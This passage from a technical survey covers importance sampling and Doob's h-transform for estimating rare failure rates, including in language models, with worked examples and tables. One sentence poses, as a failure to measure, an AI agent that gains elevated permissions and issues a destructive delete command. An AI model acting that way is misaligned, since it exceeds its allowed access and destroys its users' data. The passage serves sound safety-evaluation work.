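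A fixed tilt towards one half, with 10,000 runs per experiment, gave estimates of 2.41%, 2.48% and 2.44% in three experiments, and all three confidence intervals excluded the true rate. The fourth experiment gave 16.71% with a standard error of 14.22 percentage points. More than 99% of its second moment came from a single "rogue" run, which had ended with a low average despite the upward tilt. The fourth experiment looked the least reliable, but only its confidence interval contained the true rate.

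### Mixtures and state-dependent tilts

The simplest remedy is a mixture of proposals, with one tilt for each way of failing. In the two-tailed example, half the draws can come from a normal with mean 4 and half from one with mean −4.2. The table compares this mixture with the alternatives.

| Proposal | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Counting | 2.2 million |
| Normal with mean 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
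| 90% normal with mean 4, 10% target distribution | 6.6 million |
| Half normal with mean 4, half normal with mean −4.2 | 550 |

Hesterberg's defensive mixture, in the third row, prevents the disaster but needs three times as many draws as counting, because it samples the lower tail only through the 10% of draws that come from the unaltered distribution. The mixture of two tilts needs only about 100 more draws than the one-tailed problem did.

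Chan and Lai responded directly to the counterexamples in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007), where they proved that certain mixtures of tilts are asymptotically efficient for exceedance probabilities. A tester can also split the failure region into parts and estimate the probability of each with its own tilt, but Dupuis and Wang point out that there is no general recipe for finding a suitable split.

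The proposed method changes the tilt during the run instead. Suppose that k of the n draws are complete and their sum is s. The method finds the most likely way to fail from there, which is the average b for the remaining draws that minimises (n − k)I(b) among all averages that would lead to failure given s. It then tilts the next draw so that its mean is b, and repeats the calculation after that draw.

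With 16 normals and failure when their average is above 1 or below −1.05, the first draw has mean 1 because the upper threshold is closer. If the running sum falls below −0.4, the lower threshold becomes closer. For example, if the sum is −2 after four draws, the other twelve would need to average 1.5 to fail at the top but only −1.23 to fail at the bottom, so the fifth draw has mean −1.23. The first draw alone is below −0.4 about 8% of the time, so failures at the bottom are no longer extremely rare in the sample. A fixed tilt would keep pushing a run with a low sum upwards, and if the run failed at the bottom anyway, its weight would be extremely large.

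The estimator remains unbiased because the tilt at each step depends only on the run so far. Under the rule, the tilt is sometimes infinitely strong, which would give some possible moves zero probability and violate the support condition. Dupuis and Wang cap the tilt in those cases. At the upper cap, their two-valued system still switches from 1 to −1 with probability 0.0001.

They prove that asymptotically efficient schemes of this kind exist for a broad class of random processes. At 60 steps their scheme was no more accurate than counting, with standard errors of 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for counting. It was more accurate than counting in longer runs, where failures are rarer. The table gives their estimates from 10,000 runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

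| Steps | True rate | Counting | Fixed tilt | State-dependent tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (× 10⁻³) | 1.61 | 1.80 (0.95 to 2.65) | 1.40 (1.35 to 1.45) | 1.56 (1.49 to 1.63) |
| 180 (× 10⁻⁵) | 9.66 | 20.0 (−8.3 to 48.3) | 8.76 (8.41 to 9.12) | 9.73 (9.44 to 10.02) |
| 240 (× 10⁻⁶) | 6.35 | 0 | 6.01 (5.74 to 6.28) | 6.29 (6.15 to 6.43) |

All three intervals for the fixed tilt exclude the true rate, and all three for the state-dependent tilt include it. The fixed tilt's error shrinks from 13% to 5% as the runs get longer, because the neglected way of failing contributes less and less.

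The error can be much larger. Dupuis and Wang also simulated two servers in a row, each with room for six jobs. A run of 50 steps failed if the first server was full at least 30% of the time or the second at least 40%. With one set of arrival and service rates, the true failure rate was 5.15 × 10⁻⁹. The fixed tilt gave 0.83 × 10⁻⁹, about a sixth of the true rate, with a narrow interval of 0.77 to 0.89 × 10⁻⁹. The state-dependent tilt gave 4.82 × 10⁻⁹, and its interval included the true rate.

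Recomputing the tilt at every step can be slow, since for many processes each new tilt requires solving an eigenvalue problem. In a companion paper from the same year, *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, Dupuis and Wang show that a few fixed tilts are often enough if the probability of using each one depends on the current state and time. If the failure region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, a single tilt is enough. For other shapes, the tester covers the region with half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) and assigns one tilt to each. None of these half-spaces may contain an outcome more likely, on the exponential scale, than the most likely failure. The method also gives a lower bound on how fast the second moment shrinks, so the tester can check a scheme before running it.

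Like Hesterberg's mixture for the oil stocks, all of these remedies require knowing the ways of failing in advance.

### Stress scenarios from large deviations

Large-deviation theory can also help testers generate realistic examples of failure when they don't know the target distribution. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) does this for financial stress tests, in which supervisors apply shocks to risk factors and calculate the resulting losses. Handpicked shocks can be too implausible to be useful, and historical data may contain no losses large enough to be of interest. Deo calls a scenario plausible if it is close to one of the most likely combinations of risk factors that produce a loss above a threshold u.

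The method assumes that the risk factors have light tails and that their joint tail follows a large-deviation principle once each factor is on a common scale. This allows Weibull-type distributions but excludes power laws, under which a single extreme shock is more common. The method also assumes that doubling all the shocks roughly multiplies large losses by a fixed factor, such as two.

The generator stretches each observed set of risk factors by a map with a parameter s > 1:

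z_j → z_j · s^(κ_j), where κ_j = ln(1 + z_j) / ln(1 + the largest factor)

The generator multiplies the largest factor in each observation by s and smaller factors by less. With s = 2, the pair (9, 2) becomes (18, 2.8). The generator calculates the loss for every stretched observation and keeps those with losses above u as its stress scenarios. Deo proves that, as u grows, these scenarios concentrate around the same most likely combinations of factors as real losses above u.

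Stretching also makes large losses much more common. If a loss exceeds u with probability p, the stretched data exceed u with probability roughly p^(1/s^α), where α describes how thin the heaviest tail among the factors is. With α = 1.2 and s = 2, a one-in-a-million probability rises to about 0.24%, so 1,000 observations would give two or three scenarios with losses above u.

The output is a set of scenarios. Deo states that they can approximate tail risk "at the large-deviations scale", but that the aim is not unbiased estimation of rare-event probabilities. An approximation at that scale gives the exponent but can be off by a factor of ten, as e^(−8) was for the 16 normals. The proportions of the scenarios also can't serve as probabilities, because stretching compresses differences in likelihood. With the values above, a type of loss that is 100 times rarer than another would appear only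 about 7 times rarer. Correcting for this would require importance weights, which require the density of the risk factors. Earlier work by Deo and Murthy assumed a known input distribution and used the same map as a proposal for importance sampling, which does estimate the probability.

Deo tested the generator on simulated data from a 30-firm reinsurance market and a 30-bank network. The samples contained 250 to 1,000 observations, and the thresholds were the loss levels exceeded with probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. Deo chose s so that about 50 stretched observations exceeded the threshold. In the reinsurance market, the scenarios closely matched the distribution of losses above the 0.1% threshold, the share of firms in distress, and the concentration of losses among them. A standard alternative that joins the correct individual distributions through a Gaussian dependence model produced no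 losses above that threshold in 100,000 samples.

These results support the method for losses just beyond the range of the data, since a loss with a probability of 0.1% occurs on average once in 1,000 observations. The reference distributions came from a million simulated observations, which are too few to check scenarios for a one-in-a-million loss.

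## Doob's h-transform: a process conditioned to fail

A state-dependent tilt is based on the most likely way to fail from a run's current state. *Doob's h-transform* instead uses the exact probability of failing from that state. Applying it at every step turns the input process into the same process conditioned on failure, which is the proposal that gives an estimate with zero variance.

### The h-function

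Suppose a system moves at random from state to state. The probability p(x, y) of moving from x to y depends only on x and y, and every run ends in either a failing state or a safe one. The *h-function* h(x) is the probability that a run in state x will end in failure. It equals 1 in the failing end states, 0 in the safe ones and μ in the state where runs start.

A run in state x can fail only by moving to some next state y and failing from there, so

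h(x) = Σ p(x, y) · h(y), summed over all y

The h-function therefore equals its own expected next value. Single steps raise or lower the chance of failure, but the average change is zero. Hartmann, Kebiri and colleagues (2019), in *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression*, use this property to define the transformed process, whose transition probabilities are

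q(x, y) = p(x, y) · h(y)/h(x)

These probabilities add up to 1 over y because h(x) is the average of h(y). A step that doubles the chance of failure becomes twice as likely, and a step into a state from which failure is impossible never happens. As Du, Plainer and colleagues (2024) note in *Doob's Lagrangian*, the formula follows from Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and that the run will fail.

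If failure means being in a certain region at a fixed time T, the h-function also depends on the time. Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, compute it backwards from T. They set h to 1 in the region and 0 elsewhere at time T, then average its values at each step to get those at the step before. They extend the method to conditions on how much time a run has spent in each state, where h also depends on a running tally of those times. For a drone that fails if it spends more than 10% of a flight outside its corridor, h would depend on the drone's position, the time and the minutes already spent outside.

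### Why every run has the same weight

The importance weight of a path x₀, x₁, …, x_T is the product of the ratios p/q for its steps. Each ratio p(x, y)/q(x, y) equals h(x)/h(y), so

w = h(x₀)/h(x₁) × h(x₁)/h(x₂) × … × h(x_{T−1})/h(x_T) = h(x₀)/h(x_T)

Every intermediate value of h appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels, which leaves a weight of h(x₀)/h(x_T). The transformed process never enters a state where h is 0, so every run ends in failure, where h(x_T) = 1. Since h(x₀) = μ, every run has weight μ, however long its path, and the estimate has zero variance.

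### A random walk with a known answer

A counter starts at 1. Each step adds 1 with probability 1/3 or subtracts 1 with probability 2/3, and a run fails if the counter reaches 10 before it reaches 0. The h-function must satisfy h(x) = ⅓h(x + 1) + ⅔h(x − 1), with h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1. The solution is

h(x) = (2^x − 1)/1023

This has the averaging property because ⅓(2^(x+1) − 1) + ⅔(2^(x−1) − 1) = 2^x − 1. The failure rate is μ = h(1) = 1/1023, or about 0.1%.

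| State x | Chance of failure h(x) | Original chance of stepping up | Conditioned chance of stepping up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.29% | 1/3 | 7/9 = 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.68% | 1/3 | 5/7 = 0.714 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1/3 | 21/31 = 0.677 |
| 7 | 12.4% | 1/3 | 85/127 = 0.669 |
| 9 | 49.95% | 1/3 | 341/511 = 0.667 |

From state 1 the conditioned walk always steps up, because a step down would end the run safely. Further from 0, the chance of stepping up approaches 2/3.

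The shortest failing path is nine steps up. Its probability is (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 19,683, under the original walk and 5.2% under the conditioned walk, 1,023 times as high. A detour from 2 down to 1 and back multiplies the path's probability by 2/9 under either walk, so the weight stays at 1/1023.

A simpler proposal, from large-deviation theory, steps up with probability 2/3 in every state. This doubles the probability of a step up from 1/3 and halves the probability of a step down from 2/3, so each step up multiplies the run's weight by 1/2 and each step down multiplies it by 2. A failing run has nine more steps up than down, so its weight is (1/2)^9 = 1/512. The tilted walk fails with probability 512/1023, just over half, and multiplying this by the weight gives the correct failure rate of 1/1023.

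This tilt is also an h-transform, but it uses the function 2^x instead of 2^x − 1. The function 2^x also has the averaging property, but it equals 1 at state 0, where the true h-function is 0. The tilted walk therefore still steps down from state 1 to state 0 a third of the time, and two thirds of its safe runs end on their first step.

### Systems that move continuously

Many physical systems follow a *diffusion*, a process that moves continuously under a steady push, called the drift, and random noise:

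dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW

Here b is the drift, σ is the size of the noise and W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Hartmann and colleagues show that the h-transform leaves the noise alone and changes the drift to

b(x) + σ(x)² · ∇log h(x)

The gradient ∇log h points in the direction where the chance of failure grows fastest in relative terms. With several noise sources, the matrix σσᵀ replaces σ².

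The formula follows from exponential tilting. Over a short time dt, the change in state from x to y is approximately normal with variance σ² dt. The factor h(y)/h(x) is close to e^((y − x) · ∇log h(x)). Tilting the normal distribution by this factor shifts its mean by σ² ∇log h(x) dt and leaves its variance unchanged.

For example, take a particle on a line with no drift and σ = 1, and say a run fails if the particle reaches a distant point c before it returns to 0. The h-function is x/c, so the added drift is 1/x. This drift is strong near 0 and fades as the particle moves away. It doesn't depend on c, even though the failure rate does.

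Hartmann and colleagues describe state-dependent tilts like those of Dupuis and Wang as the small-noise limit of the h-transform. When the noise is weak, −log h depends mainly on the large-deviation action of the most likely route to failure, so a tilt towards that route approximates the full h-transform.

### The failure rate is already in h

The value of h at the starting state is the failure rate μ, so a tester who can compute h exactly doesn't need to simulate the transformed process to estimate μ. For the random walk, solving nine equations in nine unknowns gives h, and therefore μ.

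For text, there are far too many equations to solve, because the state is the whole text so far. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens. The exact value of h before the first token is a sum over all of these sequences.

Running the process backwards still requires probabilities that determine the failure rate. In *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges*, Aguilar, Baron and colleagues (2021) start at a chosen endpoint and draw each earlier state from its probability given the later one. They applied the method to a random walk that starts at 25 and steps up with probability 0.45. None of the ordinary runs they plotted passed 70 within 500 steps, but backward runs could start at 70, 130 or 150. Every path to a given endpoint has the same weight, which is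 the probability that the original walk ends there. These probabilities have to be computed beforehand, and adding them up over all failing endpoints gives the failure rate.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-variance result might seem tautological but argue that it is a useful guide for designing proposals. An approximation of h far too crude to give μ directly can still steer runs towards failure, and importance weights can then correct for its errors.

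### What an approximate h costs

Let g be any positive function that a tester uses in place of h. It won't have the averaging property exactly, so the tester rescales the new transition probabilities to make them add up to 1:

q(x, y) = p(x, y) · g(y)/G(x), where G(x) = Σ p(x, z) · g(z)

The weight of a path is then

w = g(x₀)/g(x_T) × G(x₀)/g(x₀) × G(x₁)/g(x₁) × … × G(x_{T−1})/g(x_{T−1})

Each factor G(x)/g(x) is the ratio of the expected next value of g to its present value. If g = h, every factor is 1. Otherwise the factors vary from state to state, and their product makes the weights uneven. The estimate is still unbiased if g is positive wherever failure is still possible. Computing G takes a sum over only one step, which in a language model is a sum over the possible next tokens, so the weight can be exact even though h is infeasible to compute.

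In the random walk, a poor guess can make runs long. Suppose the tester uses g(x) = x, which is correctly 0 at state 0 and rises from there, but much too slowly. The walk can then never reach 0, so every run fails, but it steps up less than half the time from states above 3 and takes a long time to reach 10. The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for 10% relative error |
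|---|---|---|
| Original walk (counting) | 0.1% | 102,200 |
| Tilt, stepping up with probability 2/3 | 50% | 100 |
| Approximate transform with g(x) = x | 100% | 1,500 |
| Exact h-transform | 100% | 1 |

The linear guess needs about 70 times fewer runs than counting but 15 times more than the tilt, even though only half of the tilted runs fail. The relative growth of g from one state to the next determines the steps, and 2^x grows at nearly the right rate except near 0.

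### Learning the push by regression

Hartmann and colleagues turn the search for h into a control problem. A controller adds a push u to the diffusion and incurs a penalty of ½|u|² per unit of time, plus an infinite penalty if the run ends safely. The lowest possible average total penalty is −log h(x₀), or −log μ, and the h-transform is the push that achieves it.

The algorithm fits V = −log h, the remaining cost from each state, as a weighted sum of a few bell-shaped functions. It simulates paths of the original process, then works backwards from their ends, using least squares to predict the remaining cost at the next time step from the present state. The slope of the fitted V gives the push. The algorithm can then simulate new paths with this push and fit V again.

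A regression can't use an infinite penalty, so Hartmann and colleagues replace h with h + ε for a small ε. The push is then proportional to ∇h/(h + ε), which nearly vanishes wherever h is much smaller than ε. They found that the choice of ε can change the fitted push considerably.

In one test by Hartmann and colleagues, a particle in a valley has to reach the top of a ridge by a given time. The true probability is 2.62 × 10⁻⁴. The fitted V was not accurate enough to give this probability directly, so they used it only to push the particle and kept the importance weights. About 68% of the pushed runs reached the ridge, compared with 0.02% of ordinary runs, and the estimate was 2.54 × 10⁻⁴. The relative error fell by a factor of about 20, which reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 400. This figure doesn't include the computation needed to fit V.

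Hartmann and colleagues also trained a neural network to learn V and its slope. The network worked on a problem with a fixed end time. It gave no reproducible results on a problem where a particle had to reach an outer sphere before an inner one, while regression had an error below 1% on a ten-dimensional version of that problem. Hartmann and colleagues warn against using either method as a black box, because both need careful choices that depend on the system.

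### Koopman methods

Zhang and colleagues avoid the control problem by approximating h with *eigenfunctions* of the stochastic Koopman operator, which maps a function of the state to its expected future value. If the process starts at x, the expected value of an eigenfunction φ after a time s is e^(λs) φ(x), where λ is a fixed number for each φ. If a sum of eigenfunctions approximates the failure indicator at the end time T, then multiplying each term by its own factor e^(λ(T − t)) gives an approximation of h at every earlier time t.

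For linear systems, the eigenfunctions follow from the equations of motion. For nonlinear systems, Zhang and colleagues estimate them by least squares from points along ordinary simulated trajectories. The method assumes the tester knows where the failure region is but not how the system gets there. Many of the trajectories therefore start inside the region to provide examples of failure, which simulations from the normal starting point would almost never produce.

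In one test, the rare event was that a two-dimensional linear system would be at least 0.75 from its resting point at time 10, which has a probability of 1.64 × 10⁻⁵. Using four eigenfunctions and 121 simulated trajectories reduced the relative error of a single run from 246.8 to 3.18, so a 10% relative error takes about 1,000 runs instead of six million. The gain was much smaller for a fluid-transport equation with infinitely many dimensions, where a push built from two eigenfunctions reduced the variance by a factor of 12.

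A sum of a few eigenfunctions can be negative in places, so Zhang and colleagues add a constant to it. The constant weakens the push, so they multiply the push by a factor c to compensate. The table shows the effect of c in a one-dimensional system with a failure rate of 1.57%.

| Push | Share of runs that fail | Relative error of one run |
|---|---|---|
| None (counting) | 1.6% | 8.07 |
| c = 1 | 4.3% | 5.05 |
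| c = 4 | 28% | 1.89 |
| c = 6 | 56% | 1.79 |
| c = 8 | 79% | 4.16 |
| c = 16 | 99.9% | 38.4 |

With c = 16 almost every run fails, but the relative error is nearly five times that of counting. The strong push carries runs far into the failure region, where the weights are tiny, so the estimate depends heavily on a few runs with very large weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose c so that about half the runs fail. The estimate is unbiased for any c fixed beforehand, because they weight every run by the exact likelihood ratio for its push.

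### Fitting the conditioned paths directly

Du and colleagues look for the paths that molecules take when they switch from one stable shape to another. They learn the distribution of the conditioned process at each moment, which they represent as a normal distribution or a mixture of several. A neural network sets the mean and spread, and the form of the model fixes the starting point and endpoint in advance.

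Training draws a random time and a state from the current distribution, calculates the added drift that would keep the process on that distribution, and adjusts the network to reduce that drift. Of the processes that reach the endpoint, the conditioned process has the least total added drift, as in the control problem. The method needs the equations of motion but no simulated trajectories, so training doesn't depend on a simulation happening to reach the endpoint.

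Du and colleagues' method also gives no failure rate. They designed it to avoid importance-sampling estimators, which they consider inefficient for this purpose. They also condition on a single endpoint, which has probability zero in a continuous space, so their h is a probability density. To estimate μ, a tester would have to cover the whole failure region and add weights.

### Twist functions for language models

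For a language model, an approximate h-function has to score unfinished text. Researchers call such a score a *twist function*. If the goal is a failing answer, the ideal twist function is proportional to h, the probability that the model's finished answer will fail given the text so far.

Yang and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and co-workers (a different group from Zhao and Chen) that learns twist functions and uses them to guide *sequential Monte Carlo*, which extends many partial answers in parallel and copies the more promising ones. The estimate of μ can be unbiased even with imperfect twist functions if it includes the weights and accounts for the copying.

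Getting the training data is harder. The method learns by contrasting outputs, and as Yang and colleagues point out, it needs examples of the failure when applied directly to a rare yes-or-no event. At a failure rate of one in a million, collecting 1,000 failing answers by ordinary sampling would take about a billion rollouts, which would already be enough to estimate the rate to within about 3%. Learned twist functions are therefore most useful when failing examples come from another source, or when one learned function can serve several tests.

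### Conditioned diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images and other data by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. This process is a diffusion in the mathematical sense, so the h-transform applies to it directly. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, use the transform to produce outputs that satisfy a fixed condition, including rare scenarios for stress tests. They leave the trained model unchanged and add g(t)² ∇log h to its drift, where g(t) is the size of the noise at time t.

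Their first algorithm learns h from trajectories of the original model. It labels each trajectory 1 if the final output satisfies the condition and 0 otherwise, then trains a network to predict this label from the partly finished output. The prediction that minimizes mean squared error is the probability of a 1 given the partly finished output, which is h.

But a good fit to h doesn't guarantee a good fit to ∇log h. If the true value is 10⁻⁶ and the network predicts 3 × 10⁻⁶, the squared error is negligible even though the prediction is three times too large. Such errors can reverse the slope. Guo and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm that learns the gradient of h separately, from how h and the partly finished output vary together over short time steps.

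Both algorithms depend on ordinary trajectories that happen to satisfy the condition. If the training data contain none, every label is 0 and the best prediction is h = 0 everywhere, which gives no guidance. Guo and colleagues bound the distance between the guided samples and the true conditional distribution in terms of the errors in the original model and in the learned guidance. These bounds do not supply the importance weights that a failure-rate estimate needs, but a tester could compute the weights from the added drift at each step.

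In *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate h without training. At each step of generation, their method simulates a batch of completions from the current state and uses the share that satisfies the condition as the estimate of h. A similar average gives the gradient, even if the condition isn't differentiable. Their aim is to generate outputs that score highly on a given measure, such as success at a robot's task.

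The estimated push is a ratio with h in the denominator, so it can become very large when h is small. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by setting a lower limit on the denominator. The limit keeps the calculation stable, but it doesn't help when none of the sampled completions succeed. If h is one in a million at the start, a batch of 100 completions contains no success 99.99% of the time. The estimated gradient is then zero, so the generation process takes its next step without any push.

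## Does conditioning on failure give an unbiased rate?

A *conditioned stress test* draws its cases from the input process conditioned, exactly or approximately, on a region linked to failure. Such a test produces many failures, and exact conditioning is the ideal proposal for importance sampling, so a tester might expect it to yield an unbiased failure rate. That conclusion needs four premises:

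1. The sampler conditions exactly on a region whose probability the tester knows, or the tester can compute the probability q(x) of each failure it produces.
2. The sampler can produce every failure that the input process can produce.
3. The region that the tester counts as failure is the true failure region.
4. The tester fixed the sampler and the number of draws before drawing the cases used in the estimate.

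If all four premises hold, the proof for importance sampling applies and the weighted average is unbiased. Exact conditioning on failure guarantees full coverage but doesn't give the tester the probability of any case. A test that conditions only approximately can violate all four premises.

### What the tester knows about the sampler

Suppose a tester receives only 1,000 independent draws from the input process conditioned exactly on failure. All 1,000 fail, whatever the failure rate μ is. A system that fails once in a thousand uses and one that fails once in a billion would give the same distribution of draws if their failures occurred in the same proportions, so the draws contain no information about μ.

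A tester can estimate the failure rate from draws conditioned on failure if they also know the probability of one failing answer. Suppose a language model has two failing answers, A and B, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷. About half of the conditioned draws will be A. The tester can read A's probability from the model and divide it by A's share of the draws, which gives a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷/0.5, or one in a million.

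*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) discusses a related method from Bayesian statistics, the harmonic mean estimator, which estimates the probability that a model gives to observed data by using parameter values drawn conditional on those data. Grosse et al. found that the estimate can be extremely poor even when the draws are exact. If the draws are approximate and miss an important group of parameter values, the estimate can also be too low. In the two-answer example, a sampler that never produced B would make A's estimated share 100% and halve the estimated failure rate.

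A tester can measure the failure rate with an approximate sampler if its probabilities can be computed and it can produce every possible failure. The random walk steered by the linear guess g(x) = x failed on every run but produced failures in the wrong proportions, which the weights corrected. Even a perfect sampler can't be used to measure the rate if its probabilities are unknown.

Many samplers fall between these two, because the tester knows their density only up to a constant. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) changes a case a little at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that uses only ratios of densities. To sample failures, a tester can start from one failing case, reject every change that makes it safe, and accept the others according to their relative probability under p. If the chain can move between all the failures, its long-run distribution is p(x) · 1_F(x)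 / μ, where μ is the sum of p(x) over all failures. The tester would therefore need to know μ already to compute the importance weights. Normalising the weights removes the need for μ, but a sample that contains only failures then gives an estimate of 1.

A tilted sampler, with density proportional to p(x) · e^(θS(x)) for some score S, has a milder form of the same difficulty. Its normalizing constant is Z = E[e^(θS)], averaged under p, and μ equals Z times the sampler's average of 1_F(x) · e^(−θS(x)). There is a formula for Z when x is a normal variable and S(x) = x, but usually not for a simulated car, so the tester has to estimate Z, for example in stages.

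L’Ecuyer, Botev and Kroese (2018), in *On a Generalized Splitting Method for Sampling from a Conditional Distribution*, analyse an algorithm that produces both failures and an unbiased rate. Each run starts with one ordinary draw and tries to carry it through a series of τ levels towards failure. After each level except the last, the algorithm makes s new attempts from every state that got through. If M states reach failure, then

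E[M] = s^(τ−1) · μ

so M/s^(τ−1) is an unbiased estimate of μ. With s = 2 and 20 levels, the divisor is 524,288, and an average of 0.52 failing states per run would mean a failure rate of about one in a million. The rate comes from the number of failing states and the known divisor. The states themselves show only what the failures look like.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove that the distribution of those states, pooled over many independent runs, converges to the correct conditioned distribution. Picking one state at random from each non-empty run can give a different distribution. Suppose A and B are equally likely failures, and each run has a 40% chance of returning one copy of A, a 10% chance of returning four copies of B, and a 50% chance of returning nothing. Over many runs, A and B turn up equally often, but a tester who picks one state at random from each non-empty run gets A 80% of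 the time.

Testers cannot compute a density for some generators, such as a human red-teamer or a language model asked to write difficult requests, so these generators show how a system fails but not how often. Search algorithms usually have the same limitation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) used a search algorithm to test a neural network that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft's camera. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 cases the algorithm chose (57%). Its estimated failure rate under the paper's model of normal approaches was 0.58%, about 100 times lower.

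### Conditioning on a stand-in for failure

Testers often can't condition on failure itself, so they condition on a region A where they expect failures, such as bad weather or requests on a dangerous topic. The failure rate then has two parts:

μ = P(A) · P(fail | A) + P(fail outside A)

The last term is the probability that a case lies outside A and fails.

Suppose it rains on 1% of drives, and a car fails on one drive in 1,000 in rain and on five in a million in dry weather. Rain contributes 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate and dry weather contributes 0.99 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.95 × 10⁻⁶, so the true rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A rain-only test, multiplied by the probability of rain, gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is a third too low. Testing more rainy drives makes this estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias. If the tester forgets to multiply by the probability of rain, the estimate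 is 0.001, about 67 times the true rate.

The rain-only test also exaggerates improvements. If an update makes failures in rain ten times rarer and leaves dry driving unchanged, the test shows a tenfold reduction, but the overall failure rate falls only by a factor of 2.5, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

Adding a modest number of dry drives still leaves a large uncertainty in the overall failure rate. In 100,000 rainy drives the tester would see about 100 failures, which gives a relative error of 10%. In 100,000 dry drives there is a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and that result would only put an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the dry failure rate. The overall rate could then be as high as 4 × 10⁻⁵, with most of the uncertainty coming from the dry drives, which seemed safe. Without any dry drives, the test gives only a lower limit on μ.

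The second term disappears if A is a necessary condition for failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Every such failure includes the delete command, so the failure rate is exactly the probability of the command times the probability that an agent issuing it has the permissions. Defining A too broadly only adds safe cases to the test, but the test misses any failures that fall outside A. The tester still has to know P(A), which may also be small and hard to estimate.

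The region a test conditions on can also be based on the wrong system. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that test programmes such as Euro NCAP take scenarios from crash databases, which cover only human drivers. An automated car might handle those scenarios well and fail in others that people find easy.

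### Learned failure regions

Moss and colleagues learned the failure region from the tests. Their algorithm fits a map of predicted failures over two inputs, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. It then lays a 500 × 500 grid over the map and adds up the probabilities, under the assumed approach model, of the grid points where the map predicts failure. The result is the probability of the *predicted* failure region, so it leaves out any failures the map misses.

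They measured the resulting error on artificial problems with known answers. One problem had two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. The table compares different ways of choosing the next test, with results averaged over five runs of 90 tests each.

| How the algorithm chose tests | Share of tests that failed | Relative error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Where the map was most uncertain | 4.4% | 4.4% |
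| Along the predicted boundary of failure | 41% | 94% |
| Inside the predicted failure region | 71% | 22% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 3.6% |

Testing inside the predicted failure region approximately conditions on failure. It found the most failures, but its error was about five times that of exploring uncertain inputs, which found few failures. On another problem, evenly spread tests correctly classified 99.2% of the input space, but the estimated failure rate was still wrong by 45%. A small strip of misclassified inputs can contain a large part of the failure probability. Moss and colleagues did not know the true failure region for the runway network, so they could not measure this error there.

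Arief and colleagues accept that a learned failure region will contain errors, but they make sure that it errs only by including safe inputs, never by missing failures. They assume that any input at least as extreme as a failure in every respect is also a failure, so an input no more extreme in any respect than a tested safe case must be safe. Their method trains a classifier and then enlarges its predicted failure region until every input outside it is safe by this rule. The enlarged region contains the whole true failure region, so its probability is at least μ.

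The second stage estimates that probability by importance sampling, with one tilt for each locally most likely failure. This gives an estimate of an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is loose if the classifier is poor, but still valid if the assumption about extreme inputs holds. A similar construction from inside the failure region gives a lower bound.

### Training the sampler and stopping the test

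A trained proposal depends on the random draws used in training. If every proposal that training could produce covers the failure region, and the tester estimates the rate from fresh draws, then the expected estimate is μ for each proposal and therefore also μ averaged over training. L'Ecuyer and colleagues similarly separate training from estimation by choosing the levels of their algorithm in an independent pilot run.

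A tester can keep the draws made during training if they weight each draw by the proposal that generated it and set the total number of draws in advance. Each term then still has expected value μ, given the earlier draws.

Importance weighting requires tests to be chosen at random. In the basic version of Moss and colleagues' algorithm, two of the three selection rules always choose the input with the highest score, so there is no sampling density to use in the weight. Moss and colleagues also give a version for systems that can fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same input. This version draws inputs at random in proportion to the score, but it uses the self-normalised estimator, so its estimates are not exactly unbiased.

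Stopping when the result looks good biases the estimate, even if the sampler is sound. Suppose half the proposal's draws are failures, each with a weight of 2μ, so the estimate after any fixed number of draws is unbiased. Suppose also that the highest acceptable failure rate is μ, and that the tester recalculates the estimate after every draw and stops as soon as it falls below μ.

Half of these tests end after one safe draw, with an estimate of 0. The others continue, some for a very long time, but the running share of failures is certain to fall below one half eventually. The system therefore passes every test, and the average reported rate is 0.43μ. If each test is limited to two draws, the average is 0.75μ. Discarding a batch because it has a suspiciously large weight also biases the estimate downwards.

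### The average estimate and the usual one

An unbiased estimator can be far too low in almost every test. Consider one that returns μ/10 in 999 tests out of 1,000 and 900.1μ in the remaining one. Its average is

0.999 × 0.1μ + 0.001 × 900.1μ = μ

A tester who repeats the whole test ten times has a 99% chance of getting the same result every time, μ/10, which is a tenth of the true rate.

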